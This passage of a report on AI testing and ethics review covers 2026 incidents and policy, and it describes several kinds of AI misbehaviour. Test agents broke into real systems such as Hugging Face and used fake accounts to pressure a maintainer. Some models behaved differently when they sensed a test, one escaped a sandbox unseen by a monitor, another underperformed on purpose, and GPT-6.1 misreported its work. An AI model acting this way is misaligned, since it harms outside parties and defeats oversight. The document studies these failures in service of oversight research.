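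But a model may consider the possibility of a test without concluding that it is in one, and may behave the same either way. The figure also needs a comparison with real use, since a model that constantly suspected ordinary users of testing it would not be distinguishing tests from use. Earlier research by Anthropic made this comparison and found internal signs of test recognition in 26% of problems from a standard programming test and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Those models could evidently tell the difference some of the time.

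Researchers also have direct evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers added such reasoning. Training against scheming had reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

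Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell how much evaluation awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company's report on the model gives almost no information about the size or direction of the change. The 43% figure covers cases where awareness seemed to influence a choice, but that choice could have been better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests. Training may have improved them, or they may have been better at noticing the tests.

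### The tests that went wrong in 2026

A model may also behave worse if it treats a situation as a test in which nothing it does will hurt anybody. This seems to have contributed to some of the 2026 incidents in which models under test broke into real systems.

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) had to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

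Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to get the answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

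Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and declined to join, while others noted that it was probably unauthorised and carried on. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read unaided, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

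Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the real internet.

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database.
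- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- **An internal research model** broke into other organisations' systems, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

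Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that judgement. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

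AISI had a separate incident in July with Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

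These incidents are a problem for supporters of testing, since Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. But it had seen milder forms of both the biased reasoning and the recklessness. Its tests had revealed the right kinds of problem but made them look much less serious than they could become.

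The incidents may also exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. The models were doing offensive security work with reduced safeguards, sometimes for many hours on tasks they could not complete. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used for the public version of ChatGPT. This is fairly good evidence that safeguards help, though OpenAI was testing its own. A test without safeguards can therefore overstate the risk from a product, just as a test that the model recognises as a test can understate it.

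### When release is too late

A check before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the main model responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The danger had begun about two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's records, agents were leaving messages for one another by 12 May and had reached the internet by 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how serious it was. Testing resumed after repairs, and the attack followed within days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

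Internal use creates the same gap, because long before its release a model may have access to company systems that customers would never see. The hypothetical unrest partners could also do harm while their product was still in development, if their analysts sent informal warnings to a police force.

Some later changes address this. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests where the models can use tools and are at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered their design.

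Both measures treat a dangerous test as an activity that needs its own precautions. Ethics committees have long reviewed experiments before they begin, and a developer could likewise have someone outside the testing team approve the test plan. The reviewer would need to ask what the model could reach if the isolation failed, who would notice, and who could stop the test. The reviewer could answer these questions without accurately forecasting the model's behaviour.

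### How well people foresee consequences

Ethics committees and impact assessors depend on human forecasts, which researchers have studied less than model tests. In 2023 Kimberly Do and colleagues published interviews with 20 computer scientists about the unintended consequences of their work. Most thought it important to consider these consequences, but few did so, partly because they had no set method and felt pressure to publish quickly. Stanford's reviewers likewise often found ethical issues that applicants had missed.

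These studies measure whether people think about possible harms. Nobody went back to find out which harms occurred, so the studies do not measure how accurate the predictions were. A researcher who listed 20 dangers might look more thoughtful than one who listed two, even if only the second researcher's two were real.

Environmental impact statements offer a better comparison. In 1991 Ralf Buckley compared predictions in Australian statements with what later happened. The predictions precise enough to test were 44% accurate on average, with 100% meaning an exact match, and they were less accurate where the actual impact was worse than expected. This is discouraging because effects such as dust, noise and water quality can be measured. Assessors of AI often have to predict how officials or customers will behave, which is probably harder.

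Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. This one result does not prove the forecasters were careless, but an impact assessment based on their expectations would soon have been out of date.

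Other forecasts have held up better. In May 2026 AISI predicted that AI systems would become harder to oversee unless someone intervened. In December Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared that prediction with AISI's tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some of them faster than expected. This is weak evidence about forecasting in general, because AISI judged its own prediction and a broad trend is easier to foresee than a particular accident.

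### Harm from parts that work

Some effects are hard to predict because they come from a sequence of components acting together. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call such a sequence a cascade. They argue that most audits examine either the underlying model or the finished application, and miss what happens in between.

Their example is a chatbot that supports the mental health of a company's staff. An employee mentions in passing that she feels overwhelmed. One component retrieves her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's software classifies the situation as a crisis. A language model writes a reply suited to somebody in crisis, and the system files a formal report, which turns her complaint into a workplace mental health case.

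Testing the language model alone would reveal no fault, since it responded sensibly to its input. A test of the whole chatbot might reveal the bad outcome but not its cause. The employer, the company that made the classifier and the developer of the language model each control one part, and perhaps none of them can see the whole sequence.

Testers cannot try every combination of components and inputs. A system with ten components, each with three possible settings, has 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, without counting what users might type. Any supplier can also change its component after the test. Neumann and Singh think AI agents will make this worse. An agent may choose its tools while it is working, so the full system does not exist until someone uses it.

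Similarly, METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack reached goals together that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this.

The unrest model could produce a cascade without any AI agents. Suppose it forecasts a 60% chance of riots in a city, and the ministry sends armoured vehicles. Residents post angry messages about the vehicles, the posts become input to the model, and the next forecast is 75%. The ministry sends more vehicles. The partners could test the model on old data for years without seeing this loop, because nobody in that data was reacting to the model's forecasts.

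### Better tests and closer watching

Defenders of testing can reply that most of these failures are reasons to improve the tests. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for benchmarks that better reflect real-world reliability. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE, which would replace a single score with a narrower claim about the conditions in which the result holds.

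Testers can also learn more from bad behaviour than from good. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes everything as simulated. This is sensible because the Anthropic incidents show that a model can be wrong about what is simulated, but it does not establish how much testers should trust a model that behaves well.

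Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. The test is useful for comparing models in that situation, but it was built after the incident.

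More realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and some of the agents then acted against real people. A closed simulation is safer but easier for a model to recognise as a test. Testers can make the simulation more convincing by copying in details of real systems, but this takes more work and the copy will never include everything.

Another reply is to release a system gradually and watch what happens. If a model would receive 10 million requests a day at full release, offering it to 1% of users first would bring about 100,000 requests on the first day. A failure that occurs in 0.03% of requests, which 1,000 trials would probably miss, would then occur about 30 times that day instead of 3,000. The developer could fix the problem before the other 99% of users encountered it. This would work well for errors that people notice and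 can correct, but poorly for a single catastrophic misuse or for harms that appear only once millions of people use a system, such as a change in voters' trust.

Monitoring is also becoming harder in some respects. In one AISI experiment, researchers told models to escape a weak simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor looked only at their actions. When Mythos 5.2 attempted the escape, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up a much smaller share of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

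Other monitors have done well. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents, and OpenAI says its existing system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running. Anthropic's separate checks on models' written reasoning would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, whose reasoning misled the checker. Monitoring therefore seems a good addition to tests, but developers would be unwise to rely on a single kind of monitor.

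### What record would settle it

Supporters and critics could settle much of this dispute if reviewers wrote down specific predictions and someone else later compared them with events. IARPA did this when it scored EMBERS's forecasts of protests. A safety tester might estimate a 5% chance that a model will help cause a defined kind of security breach within six months of release. An impact assessor might predict how many benefit decisions officials will overturn on appeal.

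The Brier score is a simple way to grade such predictions. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability a reviewer gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a reviewer gives 20 possible incidents a 5% chance each, and four of them happen. Her score is about 0.18. If one in five such incidents had happened with earlier systems, someone who used that rate and gave each incident a 20% chance would have scored 0.16, so her review would have added nothing to the prediction.

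Serious incidents are fairly rare, so it would take too long to gather convincing evidence from one developer. Suppose incidents follow 5% of the releases that reviewers rate as safe and 20% of those they rate as risky. Researchers would need about 75 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A dozen developers with four releases a year each would supply them in just over three years, if reviewers rated half the releases as safe and half as risky.

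METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, The Decoder reports. The logs would also need to include how thoroughly each company searched, because a company that searched less could appear safer. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of its four incidents. A later search of about 481 million found no others as severe.

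Independent testers could publish more than one assessment of the same model. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before release, with limited access and some information from Anthropic, and judged it a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers. METR has since published a broader study of AI's role in Anthropic's research, based on much more internal information. Comparing early and late judgements would show how often limited access leads testers to the wrong answer, without anyone having to wait for an accident.

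Predictions are hardest to score when the review changed the outcome. If a tester predicts a dangerous failure and the developer adds a safeguard that prevents it, the prediction will look wrong. Reviewers would therefore have to make separate predictions for the system with and without each safeguard, and testers could check the version without safeguards in a sealed environment. If reviewers stopped a project altogether, there would be no outcome to compare with their predictions unless somebody else built something similar.

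The record should also separate predictions about what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and what people will do with it, because reviewers might be good at the first and little better than chance at the last. In that case, a developer could reasonably rely on a test of whether its model can find software flaws, but the unrest partners would still have little reason to trust an assessor's forecast of how a ministry would treat protesters.

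## Do reviews change what is built and released?

A reviewer can predict a harm correctly without changing what is built or released. Researchers may reword a paragraph but keep the data they collected, or a company may read the warning and still release its model on schedule. To show that a review mattered, someone has to compare the project before and after it and establish that the review caused the difference. Few people have done this for AI. The largest study follows papers submitted to a conference. Most other evidence comes from companies' own documents and from checks on whether organisations obey assessment laws.

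### What authors changed after an ethics flag

Nishi and colleagues studied what happens to papers that ICLR reviewers flag for ethics review. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026, and found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. ICLR suits such a study because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, while the two other leading machine-learning conferences publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

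The team then looked for later versions of the same projects. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract and coauthors, so the researchers searched a publications database using several clues at once and read the 601 most promising pairs. They were confident that 446 of the pairs were matches.

Four researchers read the original objection in each case, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and chose one of five categories. They counted consent, access, release and oversight as procedures, and data, models, evaluations and experimental design as methods. The last column shows what each category might mean for a paper from the university half of the hypothetical unrest project, if a reviewer had objected that a government could use the work to find protesters.

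| Change after the flag | Papers | Share | In the unrest paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None observable** | 217 | 49% | The same data and model, with no answer to the objection |
| **Mainly wording** | 153 | 34% | A new paragraph warning about repressive governments |
| **Procedures and methods** | 57 | 13% | City totals instead of individual users, and code only for vetted researchers |
| **Mainly procedures** | 14 | 3% | Code only for vetted researchers |
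| **Mainly methods** | 5 | 1% | City totals instead of individual users |

Authors changed their methods or procedures in 76 cases, or 17%. Some removed identifying details, some obtained consent or went to an institutional review board, and others added safety tests or restricted access to their data. In the other 83%, they changed only the text or nothing relevant. Changes to the text can still be useful, since a reader who learns about a system's weaknesses may decide not to use it, but they don't help people whose data the team has already taken.

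The 17% figure may overstate the effect of the flags, because projects also change for other reasons and the study had no comparison group of papers without flags. The researchers read the full review histories of 25 cases and found that in six, the authors had already been following the practice in question.

It may also understate the effect, because a team that dropped its project after a flag would have left no later version to find. The researchers found no later version for 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. If 5% of those teams had stopped because of the flag, about 70 projects would have ended, almost as many as the 76 that changed.

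Another 641 flagged papers were neither rejected nor withdrawn, and the study did not follow them. This gap matters because a conference has the most influence over papers it is about to accept. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted several papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds. Authors who expected to be published may well have complied more often than those whose papers had been rejected or withdrawn.

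The review histories support this suspicion. ICLR authors can reply to their reviewers, who may then raise their scores. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and partly conceded it, but some of these concessions were missing from the version they later submitted elsewhere. The original reviewers had no say by then, and the new ones might not know about the objection. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised ethical concerns. In at least one case, that reviewer scored the paper higher than reviewers who had not raised any, so ethics was probably not why it was rejected.

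Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. One described the resubmitted papers as "mostly similar", with extra tables and metrics. Another had recruited 5,000 participants for a further round of annotation but still thought the central criticism was about presentation. The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". Three volunteers are too few to represent thousands of researchers, but their accounts fit the pattern in the larger sample.

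The study mainly proposes requiring authors to tell the next conference they submit to, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags and how they responded. An independent ethics reviewer could then reassess the concern. This would keep pressure on authors after a rejection if enough conferences took part. Otherwise, authors could choose one without the requirement. The researchers also want conferences to require a short ethics submission while the team can still change its data collection and experiments.

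### What a Critical rating changed at OpenAI

A conference loses its influence over a paper when it rejects it, but a company that tests its own model keeps control of the model for as long as it likes, so a bad result could have a much larger effect. OpenAI's documents from August and September 2026 provide unusually good evidence of the effect of one test result.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the higher of the two thresholds in its framework. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessment. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it worked as an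 agent.

The later tests were more conclusive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

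OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. Only businesses could use it at first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers before expanding access for people who defend computer systems.

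The rating changed a good deal about how OpenAI handled the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, an initial period of restricted internal use, and alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it widely. Further training made Astra refuse 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every customer session in which the model uses tools. It had estimated in August that such monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

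But OpenAI did not remove the dangerous abilities or decide against selling the model. It also went ahead despite a problem found in its tests. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. The overview also says that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI argues in its defence that testers had asked for this behaviour and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

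The defence relies partly on a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of its limitations. It added a caution, which would have been more useful to customers at launch, that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

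The effect of the rating is also hard to separate from the effect of the break-in. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, and gave both the attack and Astra's results as reasons for slowing down. It restarted that run on 28 August, before announcing the final rating. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, points out that the company's test agents had escaped at least three times in three weeks. The slowdown was therefore partly a response to harm that had already happened, and it might have been shorter if a worrying score had been the only reason for it.

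*GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the pauses may mean very little, because OpenAI already had a more advanced model, GPT-6.1, and could do most of the training for such a model in about a week. If that estimate is right, a delay of a few weeks gives outsiders little time to prepare. The delay did have the smaller benefit of giving OpenAI time to add safeguards.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1

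On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

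Both problems concern how the model tended to behave, whereas OpenAI's thresholds measure dangerous ability. OpenAI had already released Astra, which crossed the highest threshold and could break into well-protected systems, but it later withheld this model for misbehaving. The two decisions are consistent because a company can restrict who uses a dangerous ability, while a model that lies about its work could harm any customer.

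OpenAI gave up a model that was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help when it shelved GPT-6.1. But it may also have had commercial reasons for the decision, since customers don't want an assistant that misreports what it did. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI set that bar itself, and a rival with the same results might have released the model.

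Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls OpenAI's decision a delay, while Zeff describes a scrapped release. OpenAI said it would instead improve the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable, so the tests stopped one product but not work on its successors.

In both cases the company made the decision itself. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends safeguards. The company's leadership, which is also responsible for revenue, approves or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result.

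### Laws that require an audit or an assessment

Lawmakers can require reviews, but organisations may ignore the law or decide that it does not apply to them. New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few AI audit laws that outsiders have checked. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain kinds of software to score or screen job applicants has needed an independent bias audit every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

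The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software. Discrimination law still applies, however, and a rejected applicant could use the audit in a lawsuit, which gives the employer a reason not to publish it.

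In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search for the audits of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does that. An employer that posts nothing may use no such software, may believe that its managers make the real decisions, or may be hoping that nobody checks. An outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is lawful, which is the problem the paper's title refers to.

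Official auditors later found poor enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. City helpline staff sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the wrong place.

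The city relied mostly on complaints to find violations, but an applicant who does not know that software rejected her has no reason to complain. Small fines do not seem to be the main problem, since the city can charge up to $1,500 for each repeated violation and count every day separately. A year of violations could therefore cost more than half a million dollars.

Canada's directive on automated decisions has a clearer penalty, because a department is not supposed to use a system until it has published an impact assessment. Compliance is still hard to measure. In 2024 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University published a register of 303 automated tools in Canadian government, most of them federal. At the time, the government's public list had fewer than 20 impact assessments. Many of the tools make no decisions about individuals and some are older than the directive, so the gap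 between the two counts does not show how often departments violated it.

No published study seems to compare Canadian systems before and after their assessments. A department that dropped a bad idea while filling in the questionnaire would probably not publish the form, so readers cannot tell from the public list how often this happens.

### Testing by the US government

Until June 2026 the US government left the testing of advanced AI models mostly to the companies that made them. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

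Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release. A government tester who found that a model could shut down a power grid could warn its developer, but could not use this order to stop the launch. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by its August deadline.

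The government favors a voluntary system mainly because it credits American leadership in AI to talent, innovation and a refusal to impose burdensome regulation, as the order's opening section states. In the same section, the government accepts that advanced models raise new national security questions but wants the best and most secure technology in use quickly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) adds the protection of critical infrastructure as a reason. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which could use powerful models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

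The design also has some practical advantages. A company may be more willing to hand over an unfinished model if a poor result cannot block its release, and the company cannot train a model to pass a test it has never seen. The law firm Ropes & Gray regards the order as voluntary in form but significant in practice, because it creates a government-managed review period before release (*Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

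The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways the system could fail. A major developer might refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The agencies would also hold sensitive details about many models in one place, which could attract spies. The order relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear who would pay for some of the work.

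The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes having research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evidence, because they do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still decide. This would take some extra time, but it seems worthwhile when the tests are secret.

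The order is also narrow. Its tests cover hacking, so they might not have revealed either of the problems that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1.

### A recall without a public process

On 2 June the president signed an order that ruled out compulsory approval under its own terms. On 12 June his government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the company's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it had to shut both models off for everyone.

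Both models had already been through extensive testing. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, AISI and others had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round those safeguards.

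Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check its account against the order because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, the government had not published it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export law applies here, since it is unclear whether letting somebody use a model counts as an export.

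The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. CyberScoop reported that the models came back with new guardrails and classifiers against jailbreaks. The commerce secretary said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That sounds very much like licensing, which Executive Order 14409, by its own terms, does not create.

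OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models in June at the White House's request and released them in July, after technical tests and talks with officials. In the meantime, according to DW, the government wanted only vetted partners to have access. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

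These episodes are the clearest evidence that a government can change what companies release, but they do little to show that it chose well. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe models, as long as the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A published standard would also let companies prepare. Without one, a developer that fears an unpredictable ban may share less with the officials who could impose it.

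### The independence of the federal testing centre

Whether reviews change what is built and released depends heavily on who does the testing. The US Commerce Department has a small division for testing, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

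In April the government hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also acting director of the centre. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that the president had asked his science advisers for a report on risks and would maintain American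 leadership.

Both predictions could come true. A centre with more money and direct access to the president might test more models and get its warnings heard sooner. But if it does not publish its findings, people outside government cannot tell whether a model passed, whether the testers had enough time, or whether somebody overruled them. Earlier agreements between the centre's parent institute and two developers did not require public reporting either, so the secrecy is partly an old problem. In September the president asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

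### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

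Developers still do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission is more like a car safety regulator, which can order a recall, than a medicines agency, which approves a drug before anyone can sell it. A company in Anthropic's position would at least know which law the Commission was applying and could challenge the decision in court. The powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge whether they change what developers release.

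### Does the power to refuse explain the results?

The ICLR study provides the best evidence that reviewers' power matters, because it covers the same authors and the same objections at two different times. Authors made concessions while reviewers could still change their scores, and some dropped those concessions once reviewers no longer could. The export controls had a much larger effect, since they took two popular models offline at once. New York's auditors, who cannot stop anyone from using a biased tool, have had little visible effect.

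Reviewers who can refuse a project often use that power on small matters. US ethics boards can stop a study but spend much of their effort on consent forms. Stanford's panel supported every proposal in its first year, though 58% of surveyed researchers felt it had influenced their design. Advice from colleagues may be enough when a team is willing to listen and the change is easy to make.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 without an outside veto. The Hugging Face break-in had brought it a summer of bad publicity, and another failure would have damaged the company further. Liability and public criticism can therefore make advance review more effective, though the effect may fade once people stop paying attention.

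A reviewer can have the power to stop a project without being independent. OpenAI's leaders can stop the release of any of its models, but they also want to sell them. New York law requires an auditor to be independent of the employer, but the employer usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for more work next year. An outside reviewer is useful mainly when the organisation would prefer not to hear the findings, and the reviewer then needs both a secure income and some way to delay the project.

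These comparisons cannot settle the question, because the cases differ in too many other ways. People may make larger changes to a model that can attack a hospital than to a paper with a privacy problem, whoever has the power to refuse. Conferences could run a fairer test by passing on the ethics flags for a random half of the flagged papers they reject to the next conference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17% to 27% in the share of authors who change their methods or procedures, researchers would need about 265 resubmitted papers in each group. At the 2026 rate of flags, ICLR alone would supply enough papers in about three years.

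The table sets out the main cases by who makes the final decision.

| Review | What is at stake | Who decides | Can they refuse? | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ICLR ethics flag** | Publication at one conference | The conference | Yes, but authors can go elsewhere | 17% of traced resubmissions changed methods or procedures |
| **Stanford's ethics panel** | A research grant | The funder | Yes | 58% of surveyed researchers felt an influence, and no first-year proposal was refused |
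| **Tests of GPT-6 Astra** | Internal use and release | OpenAI's leaders | Yes | Some paused work, stronger safeguards, then release |
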